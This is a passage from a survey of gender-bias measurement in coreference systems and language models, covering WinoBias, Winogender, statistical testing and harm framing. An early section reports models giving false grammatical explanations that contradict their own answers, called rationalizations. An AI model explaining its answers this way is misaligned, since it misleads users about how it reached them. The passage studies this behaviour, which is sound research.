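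The researchers also ran a version with names, such as "Mary, the doctor" and "John, the nurse". The models matched the pronoun to the name of the same gender 97 to 99 percent of the time, even when this went against the stereotype. So they could override a stereotype when they had a clearer clue to gender, but this doesn't show that they would do so when they had to rely on the meaning of the sentence, as Winogender and WinoBias type 1 require.

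After each answer, the researchers asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person. Three models said yes 64, 82 and 85 percent of the time, and the fourth only 26 percent. Kotek and colleagues sorted the 720 explanations by type:

| Explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence is ambiguous | 243 | 34% |
| The context makes one person more likely | 165 | 23% |
| Grammar favors the subject or the nearest noun | 137 | 19% |
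| An openly gendered reason | 89 | 12% |
| No reason, only the answer again | 77 | 11% |
| Confused | 9 | 1% |

One model gave 147 of the 243 explanations that mentioned ambiguity, although when first asked it had chosen one person more than 99 percent of the time.

Many of the grammatical explanations were false. In a sentence where a teaching assistant reminds a professor that "he" can't go home yet, a model chose the professor and gave the explanation that this was the closest noun. With "she", it chose the teaching assistant and gave the same explanation. The sentences differed only in the pronoun, so the explanations can't both be right. Kotek and colleagues call such explanations rationalizations. They also point out that an explanation is only probable text, so even an openly sexist one is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

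### WinoBias gaps from 2023 to 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on WinoBias in 2023, and Kotek and colleagues quote the error rates. The other rows show results from the 2026 study of learner errors, before the researchers added mistakes to the sentences.

| Wrong answers on WinoBias | Stereotypical | Counter-stereotypical | Stereotype gap | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
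| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 34% | 22 points | 2.8 |
| GPT-4 | 8% | 26% | 18 points | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.0% | 40.2% | 29.2 points | 3.7 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 5.3% | 21.3% | 16.0 points | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.3% | 29.3% | 20.0 points | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.7% | 16.1% | 11.4 points | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7 points | 3.0 |

Among the Qwen models, the gap shrinks from 20 points to under 7 as size increases. Every model in the table is about three or four times as likely to be wrong when the right answer goes against the stereotype as when it fits. Larger models make fewer errors in both cases, but the ratio hardly changes. The gap for Llama 3.1 8B is about as large as the 2018 neural system's gap of 26.6 F1 points on type 1 sentences, although the scores and prompts differ.

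The researchers had a limited budget, so the five models in the 2026 study have at most 32 billion parameters. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of that year.

Some of the models' reasoning resembles what Kotek and colleagues found. Given "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him," Mistral correctly chose the housekeeper ten times out of ten. When the sentence contained learner errors, it chose the carpenter eight times out of ten, and one reply included the explanation that "housekeeper" usually refers to a woman. When "her" replaced "him" and the errors stayed the same, it chose the housekeeper every time, so the sentence was not too garbled to understand.

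It is unclear whether reasoning reduces the bias. In the quantization study, models trained to reason were generally less prone to stereotypes than similar models without that training. Pearman and colleagues found that telling models to think step by step did not reliably help, though none of their tests involved coreference.

### Confidence and combined identities

A model can resolve both pronouns correctly but be less confident about one of them. Suppose that when the pronoun is "her", a model gives the nurse a probability of 0.90 and the patient 0.10. With "his", the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. The model is right both times, so the accuracy gap is zero, but the margin between the two probabilities falls from 0.80 to 0.10. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, argue that fairness measures based on accuracy miss such differences.

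Khan and colleagues use this margin to study combinations of identities. They add one of 25 words, such as "young", "poor" or "transgender", before an occupation in WinoBias sentences. Combined with two pronouns, these words give 50 identities. The resulting test, WinoIdentity, has 245,700 prompts. For each attribute, such as age or religion, they subtract the lowest average margin of any subgroup from the highest. The table shows results for three of their five models on type 1 sentences, with the added word before the correct occupation.

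| Largest difference in margin | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added word ("he" against "she") | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Religion | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Socio-economic status | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

Comparing only "he" and "she" would have missed most of these differences. But the larger numbers are not male–female gaps, because the highest and lowest subgroups could be rich women and poor women. Pythia looks fairest mainly because it can barely do the task, with an average margin of about 0.04 on type 1 sentences even without an added word.

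The effects of gender and other attributes can also combine within an occupation. When the right answer was the mechanic, Mistral's average margin with female pronouns was −0.065, which means it leaned toward the wrong person. The margin was −0.11 for transgender women and −0.24 for gay women.

Margins fell even when the added word was "White" or "cisgender", which people usually leave unsaid. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely more on memorized sentences than on reasoning. The scoring could also contribute, because after "refers to the", a model might give some probability to "White nurse", leaving less for "nurse" as the next word.

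*The Confidence Trap* uses the pronoun that human annotators thought fit the stereotype as its gold label, so a low calibration error means that a model's confidence tracks human stereotypes, not that the model treats men and women equally. Gemma-2-9B had the highest error of six models on both pronoun tests. Its error was higher for male pronouns than for female ones on WinoBias (0.438 against 0.156), but higher for female pronouns on Winogender (0.421 against 0.372).

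### Test sentences in the training data

WinoBias has been on a public website since 2018, and Kapoor and Narayanan thought it very likely that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trained on all of it. If a model has memorized the answers, its gap will look too small. Suppose a model would be right on 90 percent of stereotypical sentences and 60 percent of the others without memorization, but has memorized the answers to half of each kind. Its scores will be 95 and 80 percent, and the gap will fall from 30 points to 15. In general, if a model has memorized a share m of each kind, the measured gap is 1 − m times the true one. Memorization is therefore a better explanation for a small gap than for a large one.

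The most direct check is to write new sentences of the same kind and difficulty and compare the model's scores on the old and new sets. If it does much better on the old sentences, it has probably seen them. The new ones remain useful only while they stay out of training data, so Kotek and colleagues printed just one of the four versions of each template. Wang and colleagues used language models and human annotators to produce SynthBias, which *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* describes as about ten times as large as WinoBias and more varied. A tester can also give a model the first half of a published sentence and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word.

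### Training aimed at known tests

Developers can also train a model to do well on a type of test without showing it the test's sentences. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) found that ten frontier models gave mostly neutral answers on two well-known direct-question tests but made stereotyped choices on WinoBias. Good results on one format may therefore not carry over to another.

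A model can also score better on a bias test while getting worse at something the test doesn't measure. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) switched off the parts of two models that contributed most to gender stereotypes. Some results on bias tests looked like improvements, but the models became much worse at factual gender tasks, such as completing "The woman is nice, isn't" with "she".

A tester can check for both problems by using occupations and formats that the known tests leave out, and by adding sentences in which gender determines the answer. A model that has simply learned to avoid gendered words will fail on the added sentences.

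### Prompt wording and scores near the ceiling

The instruction given with a test sentence can change the measured gap, as the Winogender results in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* showed. Small errors in the instruction seem to matter less. When Marcuzzi and colleagues put learner errors only in the instruction, the gap on WinoBias mostly stayed the same, whereas errors in the test sentence widened it. A tester can write several instructions before seeing any results, run them all, and publish the gap for each. A tester who chooses one after seeing the results can easily pick the one that gives the desired answer.

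When a model gets nearly everything right, the gap can only be small. If accuracy is 99 percent on stereotypical sentences, the stereotype gap can't exceed 5 points unless accuracy on the others falls below 94 percent. A tester can look at the ratio of errors or the model's confidence, or make the sentences harder. Adding learner errors to 30 percent of the words lowered Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy from 96.7 to 90.9 percent on stereotypical sentences and from 90.0 to 78.7 percent on the others. The gap nearly doubled, but the ratio of errors fell from 3.0 to 2.3, so whether the harder test revealed more bias again depends on the measure.

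## Testing whether a gap is larger than chance

Testing the same system on another 240 sentences of the same kind would give a somewhat different gap. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set. The gap on that larger set is the true gap, and the measured gap is an estimate of it.

A confidence interval shows how far off the estimate could be. If testers drew many new test sets and calculated a 95 percent interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true gap. A gap is statistically significant when its interval excludes zero, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The interval does not correct for confounds or wrong labels, which would affect the result however large the test set is.

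### How many sentences a 5-point gap needs

Ethayarajh concluded in 2020 that tests like WinoBias were too small to establish bias except in the most extreme cases, using a stereotype gap of 5 points as the main example.

1. Give each sentence a number. Half the sentences fit a stereotype and half go against it. A wrong answer counts as +2 if the sentence goes against the stereotype and −2 if it fits, and a right answer counts as 0. The average of these numbers is the gap. (Each error counts double because each group is only half of the test.)
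2. Apply Bernstein's inequality, which limits how often an average of independent numbers can stray from its true value. The chance that the measured gap is off by more than t is at most 2 × exp(−nt² / (2σ² + 2mt/3)). Here n is the number of sentences, σ² is the variance of the numbers from step 1, and m is the largest size they can have, which is 2.
3. Set this chance to 0.05 and t to 0.05, since an interval of 5 points either side of a 5-point gap just reaches zero. Solving for n gives n = (2σ² + 2mt/3) × ln(40) / t².
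4. Insert the variance. Ethayarajh uses the largest possible value, 4, so n = (8 + 0.067) × 3.69 / 0.0025, or about 11,903.

That is about 3.8 times the 3,160 sentences in WinoBias. With WinoBias itself, the method can establish only gaps of 9.75 points or more.

The calculation assumes that the sentences are independent, that the two groups are equally large, and that the variance is at its maximum. The last assumption matters most. The variance can reach 4 only if every sentence counts as +2 or −2, which happens only when the system is always wrong and therefore has no gap. For a system with 70 percent accuracy, the variance is about 4 × 0.30 = 1.2, and the same formula gives a required sample of about 3,600 sentences.

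An ordinary two-sample test requires fewer still. It assumes that the measured gap follows a bell curve around the true one, which is a good approximation for large test sets. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the gap, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies on the two groups and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sentences. With 1,580 sentences per group and accuracy of about 70 percent, the standard error is 1.63 points. The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, or 3.2 points. A measured gap of 5 points then has an interval from 1.8 to 8.2, so WinoBias is large enough to detect it. About 1,300 sentences in total would be enough for the interval to leave out zero.

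Ethayarajh acknowledges that a tighter interval might exist, but expects that existing datasets would still be too small to detect small biases. This is right for a gap of 2 or 3 points. But the figure of 11,903 is due more to a very cautious method than to a shortage of sentences, at least if the sentences are independent.

### Using the pairs

The two-sample test treats the "he" and "she" sentences as unrelated, which loses the main advantage of minimal pairs. A hard sentence is usually hard with either pronoun, and this shared difficulty cancels when the tester compares answers within each pair.

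McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the "he" answer is right, and c the number in which only the "she" answer is right. If gender makes no difference to accuracy, each of these pairs is equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level. Pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong drop out.

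On Winogender, the neural system was right on 115 of 240 "he" sentences and 105 of 240 "she" sentences. The unpaired margin is 8.9 points, so the 4.2-point gap looks no larger than chance. For the paired test, b − c is 10. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* does not report b + c, but its other results bound it. The sum is at most about 31, the number of pairs in which the system changed its answer. It is at least 20, because each pair contains one gotcha and one non-gotcha, and the system got 20 more of the non-gotchas right. So z is between 10/√31 and 10/√20, or about 1.8 and 2.2. The paired margin is at most 4.5 points, about half the unpaired one.

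The same reasoning gives limits for all three systems and both gaps:

| | Rule-based | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different answers | about 163 | about 67 | about 31 |
| Male–female gap, in right answers | 49 | 6 | 10 |
| Paired z for the male–female gap | at least 3.8 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Stereotype gap, in right answers | 51 | 32 | 20 |
| Paired z for the stereotype gap | at least 4.0 | at least 3.9 | at least 3.6 |

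The neural system's male–female gap is borderline significant, while its stereotype gap is clearly significant. In an unpaired test, the stereotype gap would not be significant (z = 1.8).

When few pairs count, the bell curve is a rough approximation, and the tester can calculate the coin-toss probabilities directly. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the standard exact test too cautious. They recommend a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split in each direction. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5 percent in 9,595 scenarios. The neural system's pairs could have split 20 to 10. In that case, the exact p-value (the chance of a split at least this uneven if gender made no difference) would be 0.099 and the mid-p value 0.071.

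### Repeated occupations

Both tests still assume that the pairs are independent. In Winogender, each of the 60 occupations has four minimal pairs, and some of these differ only in whether the second person is "the passenger" or "someone". A system that gets one wrong will probably get the other wrong too, so the second pair adds little information.

Melnikova, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, faced the same problem when they compared patients' answers with their relatives' answers, because each patient and relative answered many questions. They used a version of McNemar's test that first adds up the differences within each cluster. With occupations as the clusters, and the same number of pairs in each, the formula becomes

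z = Σdₖ / √(Σdₖ²)

where dₖ is b − c for occupation k.

Suppose that in a test of Winogender's design, exactly one answer is right in 28 pairs. The right answer fits the stereotype in 24 of them and goes against it in 4. The result depends on how these pairs fall across occupations:

| How the 28 pairs fall | Calculation | z |
|---|---|---|
| 28 occupations, one pair each | 20/√28 | 3.8 |
| 14 occupations, two matching pairs each | 20/√(14 × 4) | 2.7 |
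| 7 occupations, four matching pairs each | 20/√(7 × 16) | 1.9 |

The stereotype gap is 8.3 points in every row, but in the last row it is based on only seven occupations and is no longer statistically significant.

Clustering can also reduce the uncertainty in the male–female gap. Suppose a system always links "he" to the plumber and "she" to the tenant. It is then right only with "he" in the template where the pronoun refers to the plumber, and only with "she" in the template where it refers to the tenant. These two differences cancel within the occupation, so they add no noise to the total.

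Another way to account for clusters is to resample whole occupations:

1. Draw 60 occupations at random from the 60 in the test, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all four pairs for each occupation drawn, and calculate the gap.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the gaps is the interval.

Resampling single sentences would break up the clusters and usually make the confidence interval for a stereotype gap too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases for the same reason. *evalci* (2026) is a software library for paired and clustered comparisons.

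Correcting for clustering can widen the margin of error a lot. Miller found that clustered standard errors were 3.05 times the ordinary ones on one reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on another. WinoBias has 40 occupations, with about 40 sentence pairs for each. If the pairs' gaps had a correlation of only 0.05 within an occupation, the 3.2-point margin would widen to about 5.5 points, by a standard approximation. A 5-point gap would then be too small to detect, so Ethayarajh's warning about WinoBias could be right, but for a different reason.

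Repeated replies from a language model form clusters too. Collecting ten replies to the same sentence makes that sentence's score less random but doesn't increase the number of sentences tested. If another model grades the replies, the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that in two applications, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than ones that included these sources of uncertainty.

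### Why noise inflates absolute gaps

Once a tester drops the signs of the gaps, chance errors in opposite directions no longer cancel.

The table extends the earlier example of a system that is right 80 percent of the time regardless of gender. It covers 60 occupations, with separate sentences for men and women, and gives the approximate results to expect from many simulated tests:

| Sentences per gender and occupation | Average signed gap | Average absolute gap | Largest absolute gap |
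|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 7 points | 23 points |
| 160 | 0 | 4 points | 12 points |
| 640 | 0 | 2 points | 6 points |

A tester who published only the largest gap from the first row would report a severe bias in a system that has none. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that other common summaries of group differences have the same problem. They simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups and calculated six summaries, including the largest difference, the ratio of best to worst, and the variance. All six overstated the true differences on average, and the error grew as the groups became smaller.

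Their remedy is to use the variance and subtract the part that chance would produce:

corrected variance = variance of the measured scores − average squared standard error

In the first row of the table, the gaps have a variance of about 80 squared points, and the squared standard error of each gap is also about 80, so the corrected variance is close to zero, as it should be.

Ordinary resampling does not give a valid interval for this variance, because it adds new noise to the noise already in the scores. Lum and colleagues tried it on 100 simulated groups of 50 people with equal true accuracy. Even when they subtracted the noise once, none of the 1,000 intervals contained the true variance of zero. When they subtracted both kinds of noise, 99.7 percent of the intervals contained it. On census data, the uncorrected intervals suggested that an income classifier's true positive rate differed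 by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

Another check is to swap the "he" and "she" results at random within each pair, thousands of times, to see how large an absolute gap chance alone produces. If the pairs are clustered by occupation, the tester should swap the results for all of an occupation's pairs together. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) uses a randomization test to judge differences between measures of social bias in language models.

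### Many comparisons and small tests

A tester who checks each of 60 occupations separately at the 5 percent level should expect about three false alarms. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) told language models that they were, for example, male or female, then gave them exam questions. The researchers ran 720 McNemar tests comparing these personas, and five were significant. Two remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. When the models instead judged answers from users who gave their gender, every significant difference showed the models accepting women's answers, including wrong ones, more often than men's. A consistent direction is harder to explain by chance than a few scattered results.

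Small tests also exaggerate the gaps they do find. Suppose the true gap is 5 points and a tester uses 240 separate sentences per gender, which gives a margin of about 8.9 points. The test has only about a 20 percent chance of a significant result, and any significant gap in the right direction must be at least as large as the margin, nearly twice the true gap. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) warns that this distorts the literature if researchers publish mainly their significant findings. It recommends checking a test's power (its chance of detecting a real difference) before running it, with 80 percent as the usual minimum.

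Miller gives a formula for the number of questions this requires, which also works for comparing genders:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the true gap the tester wants to detect, and V is the variance of the difference between one "he" score and one "she" score. The table assumes 70 percent accuracy and that exactly one of the two answers is right in 10 percent of minimal pairs.

| True gap | Separate sentences needed per gender | Minimal pairs needed |
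|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 330 | 70 |
| 5 points | 1,320 | 310 |
| 2 points | 8,240 | 1,950 |

If pairs about the same occupation tend to have similar gaps, this clustering raises these numbers, and adding new occupations provides more information than adding sentences about the old ones.

### Showing that a gap is small

A gap that is not statistically significant may be zero, or it may be large but measured on too small a sample to detect it. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, make this point about audits of insurance prices. Under the usual rule, a company passes unless the data prove a disparity, so a small sample makes passing easier. Huang and Hooker reverse the burden of proof with equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation. The tester chooses a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap, and the system passes only if the data show that its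 gap is smaller.

The tester checks whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within the tolerance. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 percent because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5 percent level. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends publishing the interval with the tolerance so that readers can see whether a different tolerance would change the verdict.

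Huang and Hooker pass a system if the interval is entirely inside the tolerance, fail it if the interval is entirely outside, and otherwise give the verdict "insufficient information". The table applies this rule to male–female gaps on Winogender, with a 3-point tolerance chosen only for illustration. It includes RoBERTa, which was right on 233 of 240 sentences for each gender. The intervals are the widest that the published results allow if the pairs are independent.

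| | Gap | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 20.4 points | 11.9 to 28.9 | Fail |
| Statistical | 2.5 points | −3.1 to 8.1 | Insufficient information |
| Neural | 4.2 points | 0.4 to 8.0 | Insufficient information |
| RoBERTa | 0.0 points | −2.6 to 2.6 | Pass |

The statistical system's measured gap is within the tolerance, but the test is too small to show that its true gap is. RoBERTa passes with a tolerance of 3 points but might not with 2, even though its measured gap is zero. Testers should therefore choose the tolerance before they see the results. Smaller tolerances require larger tests. If a system is 70 percent accurate for both genders, a tester needs about 9,000 separate sentences per gender for an 80 percent chance of showing that the gap is under 2 points.

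### Sample size as a measure of bias

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, propose using the required sample size itself to measure bias. The fewer cases a tester would need to detect a difference between two error rates, the more biased the system is. Their formula is

N = ½ × ((z_α + z_β) / (arcsin√ε₁ − arcsin√ε₂))²

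where ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates, and z_α and z_β depend on the chosen significance level and power. Changing those choices multiplies every N by the same amount, so it does not affect which system ranks as less biased.

| Error rates | Difference | Ratio of errors | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 10 points | 1.5 | 319 |
| 10% and 20% | 10 points | 2.0 | 213 |
| 5% and 10% | 5 points | 2.0 | 463 |
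| 1% and 2% | 1 point | 2.0 | 2,459 |

(The last row applies their formula to an earlier example.) The measure is a compromise between the difference and the ratio. A 10-point difference counts as more biased when errors are rarer, as it would with a ratio. But the bias shrinks if both error rates shrink in proportion, as it would with a difference. In results for five face-recognition systems on white faces, the system with the smallest difference between women and men (3.0 points) had an N of 462. Another system had a slightly larger difference (3.1 points) but ranked as less biased, with an N of 946, because its errors were more common.

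Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge that N depends on the choice of statistical test. Their formula is for separate samples, so it doesn't account for the advantage of minimal pairs. It also treats the two error rates as known. The neural system's error rates on Winogender, 52.1 and 56.3 percent, give an N of about 2,450. But each rate was measured on only 240 sentences, and if the true rates were equal, N would be infinite.

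## Linking a gap to harm

A significance test can show that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that it harms anyone. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers who call a system's behavior "bias" should state what is harmful about it, to whom, and why. They point out that calling something bias is a judgment, which readers can't assess without knowing the reasons for it.

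"Language (Technology) is Power" surveys 146 papers on bias in systems that process written text. It sorts them by the problem each was meant to address and by what its technique actually measured or reduced. A paper could fall into several categories.

| | Papers with this motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
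| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

(The table leaves out 20 surveys and general frameworks.)

Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, unfairly between groups. Representational harm occurs when a system depicts a group less favorably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognize that it exists. Stereotyping is one form of representational harm.

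The largest mismatch is in the first row. Many papers gave unfair hiring as a reason to worry about stereotypes, but only four measured anything like hiring, including the work on predicting occupations from biographies. Blodgett and colleagues put the papers that introduced Winogender and GAP among the 23 with vague or unstated motivations, and the WinoBias paper under stereotyping. The problem has continued since the survey. Gautam (2025) writes in *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* that researchers in the field still regularly use words like "bias" without defining them.

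Several papers on African-American English reported only that language software works less well on this dialect. Two others, on programs that detect offensive posts, also explained how this could harm people. If a program wrongly rates posts in the dialect as offensive, websites may remove more of them, readers may think worse of the dialect, and its speakers may have to change how they write.

### Which harms a gap can show

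A performance gap can show allocational harm only when combined with an account of how people use the system. The simplest classifier in the biography study recognized 71 percent of male surgeons and 54.5 percent of female ones. If a recruiter contacts exactly the people the classifier recognizes, these figures are the surgeons' chances of hearing from the recruiter, and women are at a 16.5-point disadvantage. If an assistant also rereads the rejected biographies and finds 80 percent of the surgeons the classifier missed, the chances rise to 94.2 percent for men and 90.9 percent for women. The disadvantage then shrinks to 3.3 points, although the classifier's own gap is unchanged.

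A gap can show representational harm more directly when the mistake misdescribes someone. If a translation program refers to a female doctor as a man, the translation gives its readers false information about her. Readers usually don't see a coreference program's mistakes, so those mistakes do this kind of harm only if another program, such as a translator, uses the program's output.

### Equal accuracy with unequal costs

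Suppose a hospital uses a program to read patients' messages and flag anyone who may be seriously ill. The hospital tests the program on messages from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 100 people in each group are seriously ill.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill patients the program misses | 20 | 60 |
| Other patients it flags | 80 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Total cost, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm | 480 | 1,240 |

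The accuracy gap is zero, but the program misses three times as many seriously ill women as men. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) also distinguishes between the two kinds of error in cancer screening, where a false alarm leads to an unnecessary scan but a miss can leave a cancer untreated.

Ethayarajh's general formula can account for this, because the tester chooses the cost of each kind of mistake. With the costs above, the gap is 1.24 − 0.48 = 0.76 per patient. The gap would be zero only if a miss were exactly as bad as a false alarm, which a tester assumes when comparing accuracy.

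### Closing a gap by making a system worse

Suppose a system is right about 90 percent of men and 80 percent of women, and its developers consider three new versions.

| | Right about men | Right about women | Gap | Mistakes about 100 men and 100 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 30 |
| Version A | 90% | 90% | 0 | 20 |
| Version B | 80% | 80% | 0 | 40 |
| Version C | 60% | 60% | 0 | 80 |

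All three versions close the gap, but only version A helps anyone. Version B makes more mistakes about men and no fewer about women. Version C makes twice as many mistakes about women as the original did.

Philosophers call this "levelling down", and use it as an objection to strict egalitarianism, the view that only equality matters in judging how a society distributes goods. A strict egalitarian has to prefer version C to the original. Most egalitarians also value people's welfare, so they can say that version C is better in one respect but worse overall. The objection therefore applies only to people who treat equality as the whole of fairness. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that researchers often treat it that way by accident, because they measure only the gap.

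Levelling down is also a predictable result of common methods. Developers often look for the most accurate model whose gap is small enough. Changing the answers the model is least sure of shrinks the gap with the least loss of accuracy, since many of these answers were wrong anyway. The model gives such answers for both groups, so the method changes some in favor of the worse-served group and others against the better-served one.

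Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In the results they present, the rate rose for the worse-served group and fell for the better-served group. They also cite an analysis of image-recognition systems in which most fairness methods lowered the average true positive rate for every group.

A loss for the better-served group counts as levelling down in this sense only if it does nothing for anyone else. When Zhao and colleagues retrained a coreference system, it got worse on stereotypical sentences but improved by about as much on the others.

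Mittelstadt and colleagues propose instead setting a minimum rate for every group. With a minimum of 85 percent, version A would pass, while the original and the other two versions would fail. A system that was right about 95 percent of men and 86 percent of women would also pass, so a tester who also cares about equality would still need to look at the gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept the gap as a warning sign and object mainly to using it to choose which model to release.

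### Equal accuracy with unequal respect

Suppose a program writes summaries of medical conferences. It attributes 95 percent of remarks to the right doctor, for men and women alike. But it uses "Dr." and a surname for 90 percent of the men and only 40 percent of the women, and first names for the rest.

The accuracy gap is zero because the gold labels cover only who spoke. The 50-point difference in titles is a prediction gap, and could lead readers to think the women were less senior. A tester could add a gold label for the correct form of address, which would turn the difference into a performance gap. A performance gap can reveal disrespect only if the tester anticipated it and added labels for it.

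Mistakes can also be equally common for two groups but more insulting to one of them. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of two men who come to a lawyer's office, one with a briefcase and one in a wheelchair. They argue that assuming without evidence that the man in the wheelchair couldn't follow the discussion is more harmful than assuming it about the other man, because it matches a stereotype. By the same reasoning, mistaking ten female surgeons for nurses may be worse than mistaking ten male surgeons for dentists, but both count as ten mistakes in an accuracy score.

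### When no answer is agreed to be right

Measuring a performance gap requires gold labels, but people disagree about what the labels should be for some of the most important decisions. Wong (2026) studied one such decision, how urgently a patient needs care, in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*.

Wong gave three language models a message from a patient who had had a constant headache for two weeks, blurred vision, nausea most mornings, and spots before the eyes. In six versions, the last sentence gave the patient's age as 25, 38 or 65 and described the patient as a man or a woman. A seventh version gave the age as 38 and no gender. Each model had to recommend the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care. Each answered every version 30 times, giving 630 replies in total. The table shows how often each model recommended the emergency room.

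| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| No gender, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

At age 25, all three models recommended the emergency room to men significantly more often than to women. At 38, only Gemini's difference was significant, and at 65 there was no difference. Every reply was to the same description of symptoms, so the results are strong evidence about this message but little evidence about other illnesses.

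Wong attributes the gap to the diagnosis the models reach first. The symptoms fit idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), raised pressure in the skull without a known cause. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men, and mainly affects women of childbearing age. Gemini diagnosed IIH in all 30 replies to the 38-year-old woman but in only 8 of 30 to the man of the same age. Wong says the models treat IIH as something a doctor can handle by appointment, but for men they give more weight to a possible tumor, which calls for the emergency room.

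The age pattern supports this account, since the gender difference disappears at an age when IIH is rare. But an IIH diagnosis can't be the whole explanation. Claude mentioned IIH in every reply to both the male and female 25-year-olds, and still sent nearly all the men to the emergency room. It also diagnosed IIH in 87 percent of its replies to the 38-year-old woman and sent her there every time. Wong varied only the patient's age and gender, so the study does not directly test how a different diagnosis would change the advice.

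### Whether disease rates justify the difference

To illustrate the dispute, suppose that among 100,000 young men and 100,000 young women, two men and two women have these symptoms because of a brain tumor, while two men and 14 women have them because of IIH. A tumor is the cause for half of the men with the symptoms (2 of 4) but only an eighth of the women (2 of 16). A rule that sends patients to the emergency room whenever the chance of a tumor is above 20 percent would send all four men and none of the 16 women.

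The rule uses accurate disease rates, but it makes the two women with tumors wait for an appointment. Whether the rule is acceptable depends largely on how long a patient with IIH can safely wait. If IIH is as urgent as a tumor, all 20 patients should go to the emergency room regardless of the disease rates. Wong takes this view because IIH can cause permanent vision loss. If a prompt appointment is safe for IIH, the rates could justify some of the difference, but someone would still have to decide how many delays for tumor patients are acceptable.

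Wong did not compare the replies with doctors' decisions, and acknowledges that the study cannot show whether the men's or the women's rate is closer to correct. Many of the replies that recommended an appointment for women also called for prompt or urgent evaluation, so the three categories may exaggerate the difference. The table shows how the male–female gap for Claude at age 25 depends on the gold label, assuming that every reply that did not recommend the emergency room recommended an appointment.

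| Gold label | Right about the man | Right about the woman | Male–female gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency room for both | 29 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 90 points |
| Appointment for both | 1 of 30 | 28 of 30 | −90 points |
| Emergency room for the man, appointment for the woman | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 3 points |

The prediction gap is 90 points whichever label is right. It shows that the model treats the two patients very differently, but not which of them gets the wrong advice.

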